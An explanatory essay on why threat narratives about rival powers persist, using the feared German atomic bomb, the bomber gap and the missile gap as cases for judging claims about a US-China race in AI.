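# Why Threat Narratives About a Rival Power Persist: From the Missile Gap to the AI Race with China

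## What a threat narrative is and how to judge one

In the late 1950s many American politicians, journalists and air force officers believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Senator John F. Kennedy called this danger the missile gap. In September 1961 the US intelligence agencies, which by then had much better information, cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961, State Department text). The chief of Air Force intelligence dissented and believed that the Soviets already had about 50 and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

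A threat narrative, such as the missile gap, is a widely repeated account of what a rival can do, what it wants, and what one's own side must therefore do. It usually draws on a stock image, a fixed picture of the rival's character, such as "relentless" or "years ahead". People rely on this image when they lack facts. For example, someone who already pictures the rival as relentless can believe it has a hidden factory without seeing one.

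Some threat narratives are accurate. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports, whether sincerely or not. Including sincere claims departs from a common usage. The essay collection *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* defines threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify", though it acknowledges that several of its own contributors find the definition imperfect. One problem is that the word "attempt" makes the judgment depend on motive, and the Air Force officers of 1961 may well have believed every number they gave.

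More workable are the four signs of inflation that Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, applied to the American case for invading Iraq. Any one of them is enough:

- The claims go beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible.
- The speaker asserts the worst case on one factual issue after another, although the issues have little to do with each other.
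- Alarming intelligence gets an easier hearing than reassuring intelligence.
- The argument runs in a circle, as when officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

Kaufmann distinguishes threat inflation from ordinary caution. A planner who prepares for the bad end of the plausible range is not inflating the threat. A reader can check a speech for circular argument using only the speech itself. Finding disinterested experts is harder, and in AI policy it is very hard. For example, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article that attacks the story of a race with China, names the foundation Open Philanthropy as a funder of two research centres that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The article also discloses that Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder.

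### Capability and intention

A capability is what a rival is able to do, and an intention is what it aims to do. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. But forecasters often need both, and it is easy to miss where a finished forecast combines them.

In March 1956 the US intelligence agencies judged what the Soviet Union could send against American targets by 1959. Their National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal joint judgement, is reprinted in the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. The agencies called their current evidence "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary" and admitted that they were also relying on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements". They reasoned that Soviet leaders would think it essential to be able to strike American nuclear forces, would conclude that missiles could not yet do most of this, and would therefore put substantial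 effort into long-range bombers. Every step is a guess about what Soviet leaders would want, but an estimate of this kind ends in a figure for aircraft, and a reader who sees only the figure will take it for a finding about aircraft production.

To their credit, the agencies listed what could make the forecast wrong, including a Soviet decision to concentrate on missiles. Soviet leaders had made that decision by the late 1950s. They built fewer than 100 of the Bison, the bomber that had caused the alarm.

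Intentions can also change faster than capabilities. A bomber fleet takes years to build, but a few people can decide in one meeting to stop building it.

### Three claims inside the story of an AI race

The race narrative is a threat narrative in which the United States and China are racing for decisive superiority in AI and the United States must win. In its strongest form, the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue against such a race in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They describe it as driven by the belief that the first country to develop AGI could attain global dominance.

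The narrative bundles three claims:

- China is close behind the United States in AI, or ahead of it.
- China seeks AGI, or seeks dominance through it.
- China would not restrain itself if others did.

Speakers easily move from one kind of claim to another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model called R1. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that R1 showed the race to be "very competitive". In the same sentence, which Transformer quotes, he said that President Trump had been right to cancel the previous administration's order on AI, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 was good evidence of what DeepSeek's engineers could do, but almost no evidence of how the Chinese government would respond to American regulation.

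The claim about who is ahead looks most like counting missiles, and some of it can be measured. Outsiders can run and test an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its trained parameters. They can also try to estimate training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, from the chips a company has. Training compute is one target of the US export controls, which have limited the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong.

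Which country is ahead also depends on what is counted. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, criticizes policymakers for fixing on chips, cloud services and models while China builds up its position in less visible layers of the industry. A country can be behind in one layer and ahead in another. Critics writing in Lawfare object to the race metaphor itself, arguing that competition in AI has no finish line because rivals quickly copy what the leader learns. *The Great AI Game*, from the Viennese international affairs institute oiip, similarly observes that openly published models have repeatedly closed the gap to the leading ones within months. If that pattern holds, a country could stay ahead for years even though each of its advances is matched within months. But the pattern might break, and someone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly has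 reason to think that even a few months could be decisive.

The threat narrative about China seems to depend little on who is ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, warned in January 2025 that America risked falling behind. By September 2026 Trump was insisting that America was "leading China, and all others". Both men wanted the country to win. Since the narrative persists in both cases, it rests on something else, most likely a belief about what China wants.

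*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) states that "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win". Evidence of whether a state is trying to win comes from its plans, its budgets, how it allocates computing power, and what its leaders tell their own officials. The reporter for Transformer notes that China's main national blueprint for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence, although the heads of several Chinese companies do talk of pursuing AGI. The answer may therefore depend on whether "China" means the government or a handful of firms. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were racing, "at any rate in public". That qualification is serious because a government with a secret programme would also publish an unremarkable plan.

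American conduct shows how hard intentions are to read, even in a country with a free press. A Chinese analyst could conclude that Washington is racing because its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title. But the analyst could also conclude that it isn't, because the US has repeatedly loosened its export controls and now allows Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions.

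The claim about restraint can only be tested indirectly, because the United States has not slowed down and nobody can observe how China would respond if it did. The relevant evidence is whether Beijing has kept agreements that required it to give something up, whether it holds back its own companies, and whether outsiders could check its compliance. Test scores and planning documents don't answer the question. China might refuse limits it thought were designed to keep it poor even if it had no interest in AGI, while a China that badly wanted AGI might accept limits because it feared losing control of the technology.

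Of the three claims, this one has the most influence in domestic politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that both American parties share the sentiment that the country must not lose, so regulation must not slow it down. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". Acting on the claim may also help make it true. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the race narrative takes hold, China may feel compelled to start racing even if it is not racing today. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind.

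Even if all three claims are true, the advice to race does not follow. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a LessWrong post, identifies the missing premise that an all-out American effort remains the best bet even after rivals have reacted to it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote and oppose this recommendation in *Against racing to AGI*. They doubt that a race to AGI is under way, but a reader who disagrees with them about that could still accept that racing would be a mistake.

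### Four questions to put to any case

The same questions serve for missiles and for AI:

1. What did the believers claim?
2. What did anyone know at the time?
3. What contrary evidence reached the believers?
4. How did they answer it?

The claim should include any number or date the believers gave, as in "The Soviets will have 250 launchers by mid-1963." Almost no discovery could disprove a vaguer version such as "The Soviets are ahead."

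Asking what people knew at the time guards against hindsight and separates what they had seen from what they had inferred. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) could not confirm a single ICBM launch site outside the Soviet test range, yet it thought the evidence was reasonably good for at least two to four operational complexes. That estimate was defensible, but it rested on inference.

Evidence counts against a narrative if it is less likely when the narrative is true than when it is false. A Chinese plan that does not mention AGI counts against the race narrative only to the extent that a racing government would have been likely to mention it. The evidence must also have reached the people who repeat the narrative. Someone who repeats a false claim because they had no access to the refutation is badly informed rather than stubborn.

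Believers faced with contrary evidence may change their minds, decide that the rival staged the evidence, or move to a neighbouring claim. A narrative that bundles several claims makes the last response easy. A believer told that the Chinese government has no plan for AGI can reply that Chinese companies are only months behind, which shifts the conversation from intention to capability without conceding anything. Kaufmann uses the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's term "nonevaluation" for a debate in which those in power ignore or suppress an awkward assessment, so that nobody has to answer it.

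A threat narrative persists, in the strict sense, only if confidence in it did not fall after evidence arrived that should have lowered it. A paper in the State Department's published records shows that in the summer of 1961, before the September estimate, officials were already calling the standing figure of 50 to 100 Soviet launchers "probably too high". Their belief in that figure had lasted a while, but it did not persist in this sense because they came to doubt it. The Air Force dissent is a better candidate, but it qualifies only if the new evidence against the higher count was strong enough.

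### True alarms and the choice of cases

A persistent belief may be true. When the US agencies cut their count of Soviet launchers in September 1961, they kept their view that Soviet leaders wanted a force of several hundred. They had reason to keep it, because the new evidence was mainly about how many launchers existed, and the view held up rather well. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American projections during the 1960s tended to be too low, because analysts failed to see how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. Anyone who had concluded from the missile gap that alarms about Soviet missiles were unfounded would have been wrong within the decade.

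The other difficulty is how cases become famous. Cavanaugh (2007), in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, studied early estimates of the Soviet threat, the escalation in Vietnam and the 2003 war in Iraq. He chose them because they were important and because in each an administration had to make its case to Congress and the public. That selection suits a study of how threat inflation succeeds, but it cannot show how common threat inflation is, because every case is an example of it.

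Histories of threat inflation cover only false alarms, so a reader cannot learn from them how often alarms are false. Suppose that governments raised 100 alarms about rivals over a century and that 80 were sound. Historians would still have 20 false alarms to write about, and their books would read much the same as if 80 had been false. It is also not always clear afterwards which alarms were sound. A government that takes a warning seriously may arm, and the rival may hold back as a result. Critics may then cite the quiet that followed as proof that there was never anything to fear.

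A famous case can show how an error came about. Kaufmann grants that nobody can predict the future from the single case of Iraq. However, he argues that four of the five causes he identifies, including the president's control of intelligence, are built into the American political system and could operate again. That is a reason to look for the same causes elsewhere, but it doesn't justify concluding that the next alarm is false.

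*Alarums and Excursions*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that has long favoured a smaller American role abroad, argues that fears tend to outlast the dangers that caused them and that reactions to new threats are often slow. If both claims are right, a government can be too frightened of an old rival and too calm about a new danger in the same year. A fair set of cases therefore has to include both alarms that proved sound and dangers that doubters dismissed.

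## 1939–1945: the feared German atomic bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium atoms could split when struck by neutrons. Physicists elsewhere soon realised that this process, nuclear fission, might power a new kind of bomb. War broke out in Europe the following September, and scientists in Britain and the United States, many of them refugees from Hitler, feared that Germany would build such a bomb first. Their fear helped start the American programme that became the Manhattan Project. The United States dropped its first two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered without having come close to making one.

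### Why the fear was reasonable in 1942

By the summer of 1942 American scientists agreed that Germany was ahead, with estimates of its lead ranging from six months to three years. In June Arthur Compton, who directed the physics work at Chicago, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he warned, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". American bombs were not expected until a year later.

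Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, explains why sensible people feared a German atomic bomb. German science had long been the best in the world, and its most admired physicist, Werner Heisenberg, had stayed in Germany. He had toured American universities in the summer of 1939 and refused every job his friends there offered him, and most of them concluded that he was a nationalist at heart. Germany held the uranium mine at Joachimsthal in occupied Czechoslovakia and had stopped selling the ore. In 1940 it captured Europe's only working plant for heavy water, which slows neutrons and so helps a reactor run. The plant was in Norway. Peter Debye, a Dutch physicist who had directed the leading physics institute in Berlin, reached America in January 1940. He reported that practically everyone in Germany who knew anything about atomic physics was going in and out of his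 old institute.

Germany also had a real head start. On 24 April 1939, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of very powerful explosives, according to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work. Albert Einstein did not sign his warning to President Roosevelt until August. General Leslie Groves, who later ran the Manhattan Project, estimated that the US government had spent only about $300,000 on fission research by November 1941.

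Some of the other evidence was less reliable. In June 1942 Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had drafted Einstein's letter, passed Compton a story from the previous September. A German physicist's son had arrived from Switzerland and told a friend of Szilard's that the Germans "got a chain reaction going". Six weeks later Compton wrote to a colleague that he had "apparently reliable information" of a German chain reaction, although no German reactor ever sustained one. If he was relying on Szilard's story, it had come to seem more credible only because it had been passed along.

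The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, regards Compton's alarm as genuine and the fears of that time as arguably justified. He also points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on the German work and wanted a faster American programme, which a German threat helped him to get. Compton assumed that German scientists were as able as his own and had noticed the same possibilities, which they had. He also assumed that they would act on them as the Americans were doing. This is an example of mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and sets priorities as one's own side does. Compton was wrong in this case because the Germans judged a bomb to be harder and riskier than the Americans did.

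Mirror-imaging also helps explain why the fear peaked when it did. Most of the facts about Heisenberg, the ore and the heavy water were two or three years old by 1942. Houghton argues that the new element was American progress. In the first months of that year, scientists at Berkeley and Chicago found that a bomb would need less uranium than they had thought and that they could probably produce the material in quantity. They assumed that the Germans could do the same, so their own results made them more afraid of Germany.

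### Two programmes part ways

In June 1942 Bush obtained Roosevelt's permission to move from experiments to production. That month the German scientists decided that separating the uranium isotopes needed for a bomb was too difficult in wartime, and turned to reactors. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe had wrongly concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor, which left the Germans dependent on scarce heavy water. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, writes that Heisenberg thought a bomb possible in principle, but only after many years and enormous industrial spending. Gottstein is sympathetic to Heisenberg, but Wellerstein's account of the decision is much the same.

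From then on, the American effort was far larger than the German one. The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Heisenberg recalled in 1967 that Germany had spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research during the war. At the official pre-war exchange rate, that is roughly $2 million, a thousandth of the American figure. Even if he misremembered by a good deal, German spending would still have been far smaller. He also guessed that German rockets had cost 200 or 300 million marks, so the regime could pay for a large weapons programme when it believed in one.

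Research groups at universities and institutes continued to carry out the German nuclear work. In August 1945, Heisenberg and nine other German scientists were held under guard at Farm Hall, an English country house. He told the others that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask their government for 120,000 men. Walker reconstructs these conversations in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* from recordings the British made with hidden microphones.

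The Germans did not think they were racing anyone. At Farm Hall, the physicist Walther Gerlach said they had known "absolutely nothing" about enemy uranium research (quoted in Wellerstein's earlier post, *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project*, 2013). Bernstein and Cassidy add that the German scientists had believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg first guessed that some American dilettante had made the story up.

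The German physicists' motives remained unclear even though their conversations were secretly recorded. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's close colleague, suggested that they had failed because all the physicists, on principle, had not wanted to succeed. Erich Bagge, who was held with them, privately called this absurd. Bernstein and Cassidy regard the claim as self-serving, which seems right, since the men began to make it only after they learned that they had lost. Whatever their motives, it is clear that they had built little.

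### What the Allies learned, and when

British intelligence was the first to conclude, by the end of 1943, that the German programme was making no real progress. It had a well-placed spy in Germany, Paul Rosbaud, a chemist who worked for a scientific publisher. It could also follow Heisenberg's movements rather easily, and it saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require. A popular account, Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), criticises Allied agencies for failing to share their findings. But Groves had the British judgement by 17 January 1944, when he replied to it in a memo to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington.

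Groves agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But he called the British evidence "indirect and negative" and wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". Before he would disregard the danger, he wanted someone to explain away both the repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material and the early interest of its scientists. Neither was strong evidence of a bomb project, because Germany would have had the uranium it captured whether or not it was making a bomb, and scientists who were interested in 1939 could have given up since.

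The more likely a large programme was to be noticed, the more the silence from Germany should have reassured Groves. He was better placed than almost anyone to judge this, because more than nine-tenths of his own budget went on building factories and producing the explosive material. Wellerstein observes that as the American effort grew, it became ever less likely that the Allies had simply missed a German one. But the British had not been looking as hard as they might have. Charles Frank, who worked in British scientific intelligence, recalled in an interview for the American Institute of Physics that his section kept a "watching brief" on nuclear matters. There was no general order for all intelligence sources to send in such material.

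Groves admitted that the worst case was improbable, so by the test Kaufmann applied to the Iraq debate, he was being cautious rather than inflating the threat. His caution was also convenient, because the prospect of a German bomb was, as Wellerstein remarks, so unacceptable that the mere possibility could justify nearly anything.

The Allies also prepared for a radioactive attack on the Normandy landings of June 1944, because a country with a working reactor but no bomb could still scatter radioactive material on troops or cities. Compton had suggested such weapons for American use in 1941, and by the summer of 1942 he expected German ones within months. Some Chicago scientists were so sure that Hitler would attack their city on Christmas Day 1942 that they sent their families to the country. Before the landings, Groves sent an officer to brief General Eisenhower on the danger. Some American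 officers carried Geiger counters ashore, and army doctors had instructions to look out for radiation sickness. No attack came, but the precaution was sound, because a few detectors cost little and the British had ruled out German factories more convincingly than a German reactor.

By mid-1944, officials had begun to talk about the German threat differently. *Manhattan* (Jones 1985), the US Army's official history, describes America in early 1943 as engaged in "what was believed to be a desperate race with Germany". In February 1944 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, still told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was defending money already spent by telling some of the same men that there had been a serious race "in the early part of this effort".

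Proof came only with the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies and searched for German research. It began in December 1943 in Italy, where it found little. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, two scientists told its members that a German bomb, if anyone was working on one, would take at least a decade. By the summer of 1944 the mission had 33 scientists, led by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit.

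In November 1944 Alsos reached Strasbourg, where Weizsäcker had held a post. He was away in Germany but had left his papers and correspondence behind. According to Big Think, Goudsmit read the captured documents by candlelight while shells fell on the city, and realized that the Germans were far from building a bomb. The mission had also interviewed scientists, inspected laboratories and tested river water for radioactivity. Late that month Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time". The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023) quotes Groves, who later called the Strasbourg papers the "most complete, dependable" material.

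Goudsmit still wanted confirmation, and Groves seems to have kept some doubt until the Allies seized the remaining German scientists and materials in spring 1945. On 13 March 1945 the astronomer Gerard Kuiper, who served with Alsos, wrote to a colleague that it would be wiser to worry about "the chance we still have of losing it" than to expect victory within days. He was thinking of "certain high explosives", which probably meant an atomic bomb. *Forgotten Creators* (Rider Institute, 2025), a compilation that argues for a much more advanced German programme, reprints the letter. Wellerstein rejects the best-known argument of that kind, by the German historian Rainer Karlsch, but accepts that some of Karlsch's documents point to things Alsos missed.

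The Allies were able to check whether their fear of a German bomb was justified, which few who later feared a rival power could do. They were already at war with Germany, and nobody on their side doubted that Hitler would use an atomic bomb if he had one, so the open question was almost entirely about Germany's capability. Allied armies could then inspect the German laboratories. Between states at peace, analysts usually have to estimate both capability and intention from a distance, and they may never find out how wrong they were.

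### The project without its premise

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He had begun to doubt that purpose well before Strasbourg, because the Americans were taking so long, even with their resources, that he thought the Germans were unlikely to be first. He stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding "a shortcut", as he explains in an interview reprinted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009). When he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project long before, he asked to leave.

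Security officers then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the dated conversations in it were invented. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Wellerstein describes him as the only scientist who left the laboratory on these grounds, but notes that a biographer has suggested additional motives.

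In his 1985 account, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat asks why other scientists stayed. Many wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some feared for their careers. Others believed the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Rotblat describes these as the scientists with a social conscience and says most of their colleagues were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

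Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but the war with Japan was an equally good reason to finish it. At the end of 1944 the Pacific war was still killing people on both sides, and the bomb might stop it. Bush had already discussed possible use against Japan with Roosevelt in June 1943, and had told him that "our point of view or our emphasis on the program would shift" in that event.

Other evidence suggests that by then the project had purposes beyond the war and would have continued even without Japan. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing four decades later and did not claim to remember the exact words. But Alsos also shifted its focus from Germany to the Soviets. Once it had established that there was no German bomb, its superiors kept it in Europe to capture German scientists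 and uranium before the Soviet army could. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) finds that fear about the post-war world was already replacing fear of Germany among the project's scientists in 1943.

Only a Japanese surrender early in 1945, before the bomb was ready, would have shown whether the war with Japan was keeping the project going. If Rotblat understood Groves correctly, Groves would have continued even then. So the war with Japan may well have justified continuing, but it was probably not the reason the project continued. Rotblat was the only one who left the project over the news from Germany, and because security rules stopped him from explaining why, his colleagues never had to answer his reasons.

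Walker doubts that the United States would have invested so heavily without credible reports of a German project, or that the Soviet Union would have made a comparable effort without Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If he is right, a largely imaginary race with Germany led to a real one with the Soviet Union, though in 1942 nobody could safely have assumed that Germany had given up. People who invoke the Manhattan Project as a model, as the congressional commission on China did in 2024 when it proposed a similar programme for AGI, usually have its technical success in mind.

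Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb also misled the Americans about the Soviet Union. Groves reasoned that if a country with German industry could not build a bomb, the Soviet Union would need 20 years or more. Others blamed the failure on dictatorship and expected Soviet science to suffer from the same rigidity. Houghton finds that nearly everyone in power assumed there was plenty of time, and the government let its atomic intelligence service fall apart after the war. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

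## 1955–1961: the bomber gap and the missile gap

Once the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, American planners needed to know whether it could deliver one to an American city. They had little information, because the Soviet authorities had sealed their borders and hidden bomber bases and weapons plants from foreigners. For some years, Washington's main informants on Soviet military sites were returning prisoners of war. By 1956 many American officials believed that the Soviets were overtaking them in long-range bombers. Soon after that scare faded, a larger one began over intercontinental missiles. In both cases, the Soviet force was a fraction of the size Americans had feared.

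### The bomber gap

Western observers first saw the Bison, a new Soviet jet bomber, in the spring of 1954. Over the next year they reported more than 30 of them. They had seen only 10, according to *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's history of its spy planes. At a Soviet air show in 1955, the same group flew past, circled out of sight and flew past again.

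Thirty bombers in the air suggested that the Soviets were building them quickly, and much of the alarm was about how many more they would build. Early in 1956 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, told a Senate committee that the Soviets already had more Bisons than the United States had B-52s, its new heavy bomber. He said they would keep that advantage for some time "if they keep on the production curve we are now predicting", but that curve was an American guess.

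President Eisenhower wanted better evidence but feared that sending aircraft over the Soviet Union might start a war. In June 1956 he allowed the CIA ten days of flights by the U-2, a new spy plane that cruised at around 70,000 feet, where Soviet fighters could not reach it. Between 20 June and 10 July, U-2s made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union, and photographed nine long-range bomber bases. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers, but the CIA's photo interpreters found none at the nine bases.

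Pedlow and Welzenbach, who had full access to the CIA's records, report that the July U-2 photographs settled the argument for officials who could see them, and that the White House relied on them to refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52s. An empty base does not prove that a factory is idle, but a fleet of 100 heavy bombers would have to be kept at some base. Some popular accounts say instead that the first U-2 pictures showed a base crowded with Bisons and so fed the scare.

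Very few people could see the U-2 photographs. The CIA had told only a handful of senior members of Congress that the plane existed. When the agency issued lower figures for Bison production in November 1956, it gave no source for them. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the earlier figures to get more money, or that the White House had ordered lower ones to save money. Those who knew the real reason were not free to reveal it. Even inside the CIA, the security office limited access according to people's jobs and kept U-2 material out of the agency's publications, so many of its analysts worked without the best evidence available.

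### Sputnik and the missile forecasts

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the world's first artificial satellite, and a month later it put a dog into orbit. Americans who had assumed that their country led the world in technology were shaken. According to American Heritage, people joked at the time that Americans would find Russians on the other side of the moon. Bird and Bird, writing in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, report that the US government put money into science teaching and student aid, and started or speeded up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

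The Soviet successes showed that Soviet engineers could build a very large rocket that worked, but gave little indication of how many such rockets Soviet leaders would choose to deploy as weapons. The missile behind these successes, which Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds and needed enormous launching facilities. These were serious drawbacks in a weapon, though tolerable for a space programme.

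American estimators had to produce numbers anyway. In CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, issued in December 1957, they judged that the programme had "an extremely high priority", if it was not already on a "crash" basis. They expected a first operational capability of up to 10 prototype missiles by mid-1959. They acknowledged that 10 was an arbitrary definition, as was the figure of 500 for a "substantial" capability. The following year the agencies issued a replacement, which the State Department reprints as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. The forecast was now 100 missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500, the same arbitrary figure, by 1961 or 1962.

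These numbers described what the Soviets could build if they tried hard, and did not come from watching missile factories. In the National Security Archive's *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-5-57*, a review of an earlier forecast, the estimators admitted that they could judge Soviet production only by its "feasibility and reasonability". In *NIE 11-12-55*, issued in December 1955, they had worked from Soviet use of German missile experience, the American missile programme and what they supposed the Soviet military would need. Like Compton in 1942, they inferred a rival's programme partly from their own. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the public debate then compared this possible Soviet force with the force that the United States actually planned.

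The table compares the main forecasts with what happened. Several come from a study by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprint. The forecasts made later in 1960 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The 1957 and 1958 forecasts, like the columnist Joseph Alsop's, are for missiles. From 1960 the agencies counted launchers, because a missile without a launcher is not an immediate threat.

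| Who and when | Forecast of Soviet ICBMs | Soviet launchers in place |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 | None (the first missile went on duty in January 1960) |
| Air Force, late 1957 | 500 in 1960 | 4 in mid-1960 |
| US agencies, 1958 | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 by 1961–62 | 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
| Joseph Alsop, late 1950s | 1,500 by 1963 | 91 in mid-1963 |
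| US agencies, February 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961, 350–450 in mid-1963 | 4, then 91 |
| Air Force, February 1960 | 185 in mid-1961, 640 in mid-1963 | 4, then 91 |
| CIA, later in 1960 | 150 in mid-1961, 400 in mid-1963 | 4, then 91 |
| Army and Navy, later in 1960 | 50 in mid-1961, 200 in mid-1963 | 4, then 91 |
| Air Force, later in 1960 | 200 in mid-1961, 700 in mid-1963 | 4, then 91 |
| US agencies except the Air Force, September 1961 | 10–25 at the time, 75–125 in mid-1963 | 4, then 91 |
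| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 in mid-1961, about 250 in mid-1963 | 4, then 91 |

Histories give different totals for the Soviet force because they count different things, but all the totals are far below the forecasts of 1960. The CIA, analysing the whole programme in hindsight, credited the Soviets with four launchers in mid-1961. The Arms Control Association gives two missiles deployed by the end of 1960. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers that could fire at the United States. The low end covered the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, and one operational base, while the high end allowed for a few more bases that nobody had found.

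### What kept the belief alive

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to encourage the American belief in a missile gap. In December 1958 a Soviet delegate at a conference in Geneva announced that ICBMs were in mass production. Khrushchev repeated the claim to a Communist Party congress two months later, and in November 1959 he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. When his son asked him at the time why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles did not matter much and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power".

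The Soviet missile programme had stalled by the time the boasting about mass production began. The Soviets launched no ICBM from Tyuratam between 29 May 1958 and 17 February 1959. American analysts noticed the pause but disagreed about the reason. The CIA correctly inferred that the missile was having problems, while the Air Force assumed that testing had stopped because the missile was ready to deploy. By the Air Force's reasoning, either frequent tests or no tests would have indicated a programme that was advancing or complete, so very little evidence could have been reassuring.

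Eisenhower was sceptical of Soviet boasts. Asked about one, he remarked that the Soviets also claimed to have invented the telephone. But not everyone in his government shared his scepticism. In a June 1959 paper, two of the CIA's leading missile analysts accepted Soviet mass production of missiles as a fact.

Later that summer, the CIA did change its view in response to contrary evidence. A panel of outside experts and military missile chiefs had expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 test firings between November 1958 and July 1959. By late August the Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the pace was "deliberate", and the agencies dropped the idea that the Soviets were running a crash programme. The agencies also changed their method. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the new estimate described what the Soviets would probably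 do, whereas earlier ones had described what they could do.

Gates's predecessor, Neil McElroy, had testified a year earlier that the Soviets might have three ICBMs for every American one in the early 1960s. Senators remembered this and were suspicious of the better news. On 29 January 1960 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, appeared before a joint session chaired by Lyndon Johnson, who wanted to know "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles faced hours of hostile questions. His figures drew on evidence from U-2 flights, but he could not say so because the aircraft was still secret. As in 1956, a well-founded correction looked politically motivated because officials had to hide the evidence for it.

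There was also little of that evidence to hide. Eisenhower feared that losing an aircraft would wreck his negotiations with Moscow, and he sent no U-2 over Soviet territory for more than 16 months before July 1959. In February 1959 McElroy pressed him to resume the flights, arguing that critics would never believe Dulles without photographs. Eisenhower replied that reconnaissance satellites were coming along and that the Soviets could not build a force capable of a first strike in the near future. He was right on both points, and about the danger of losing an aircraft. On 1 May 1960, two weeks before a summit in Paris, the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, which ended the flights over the Soviet Union.

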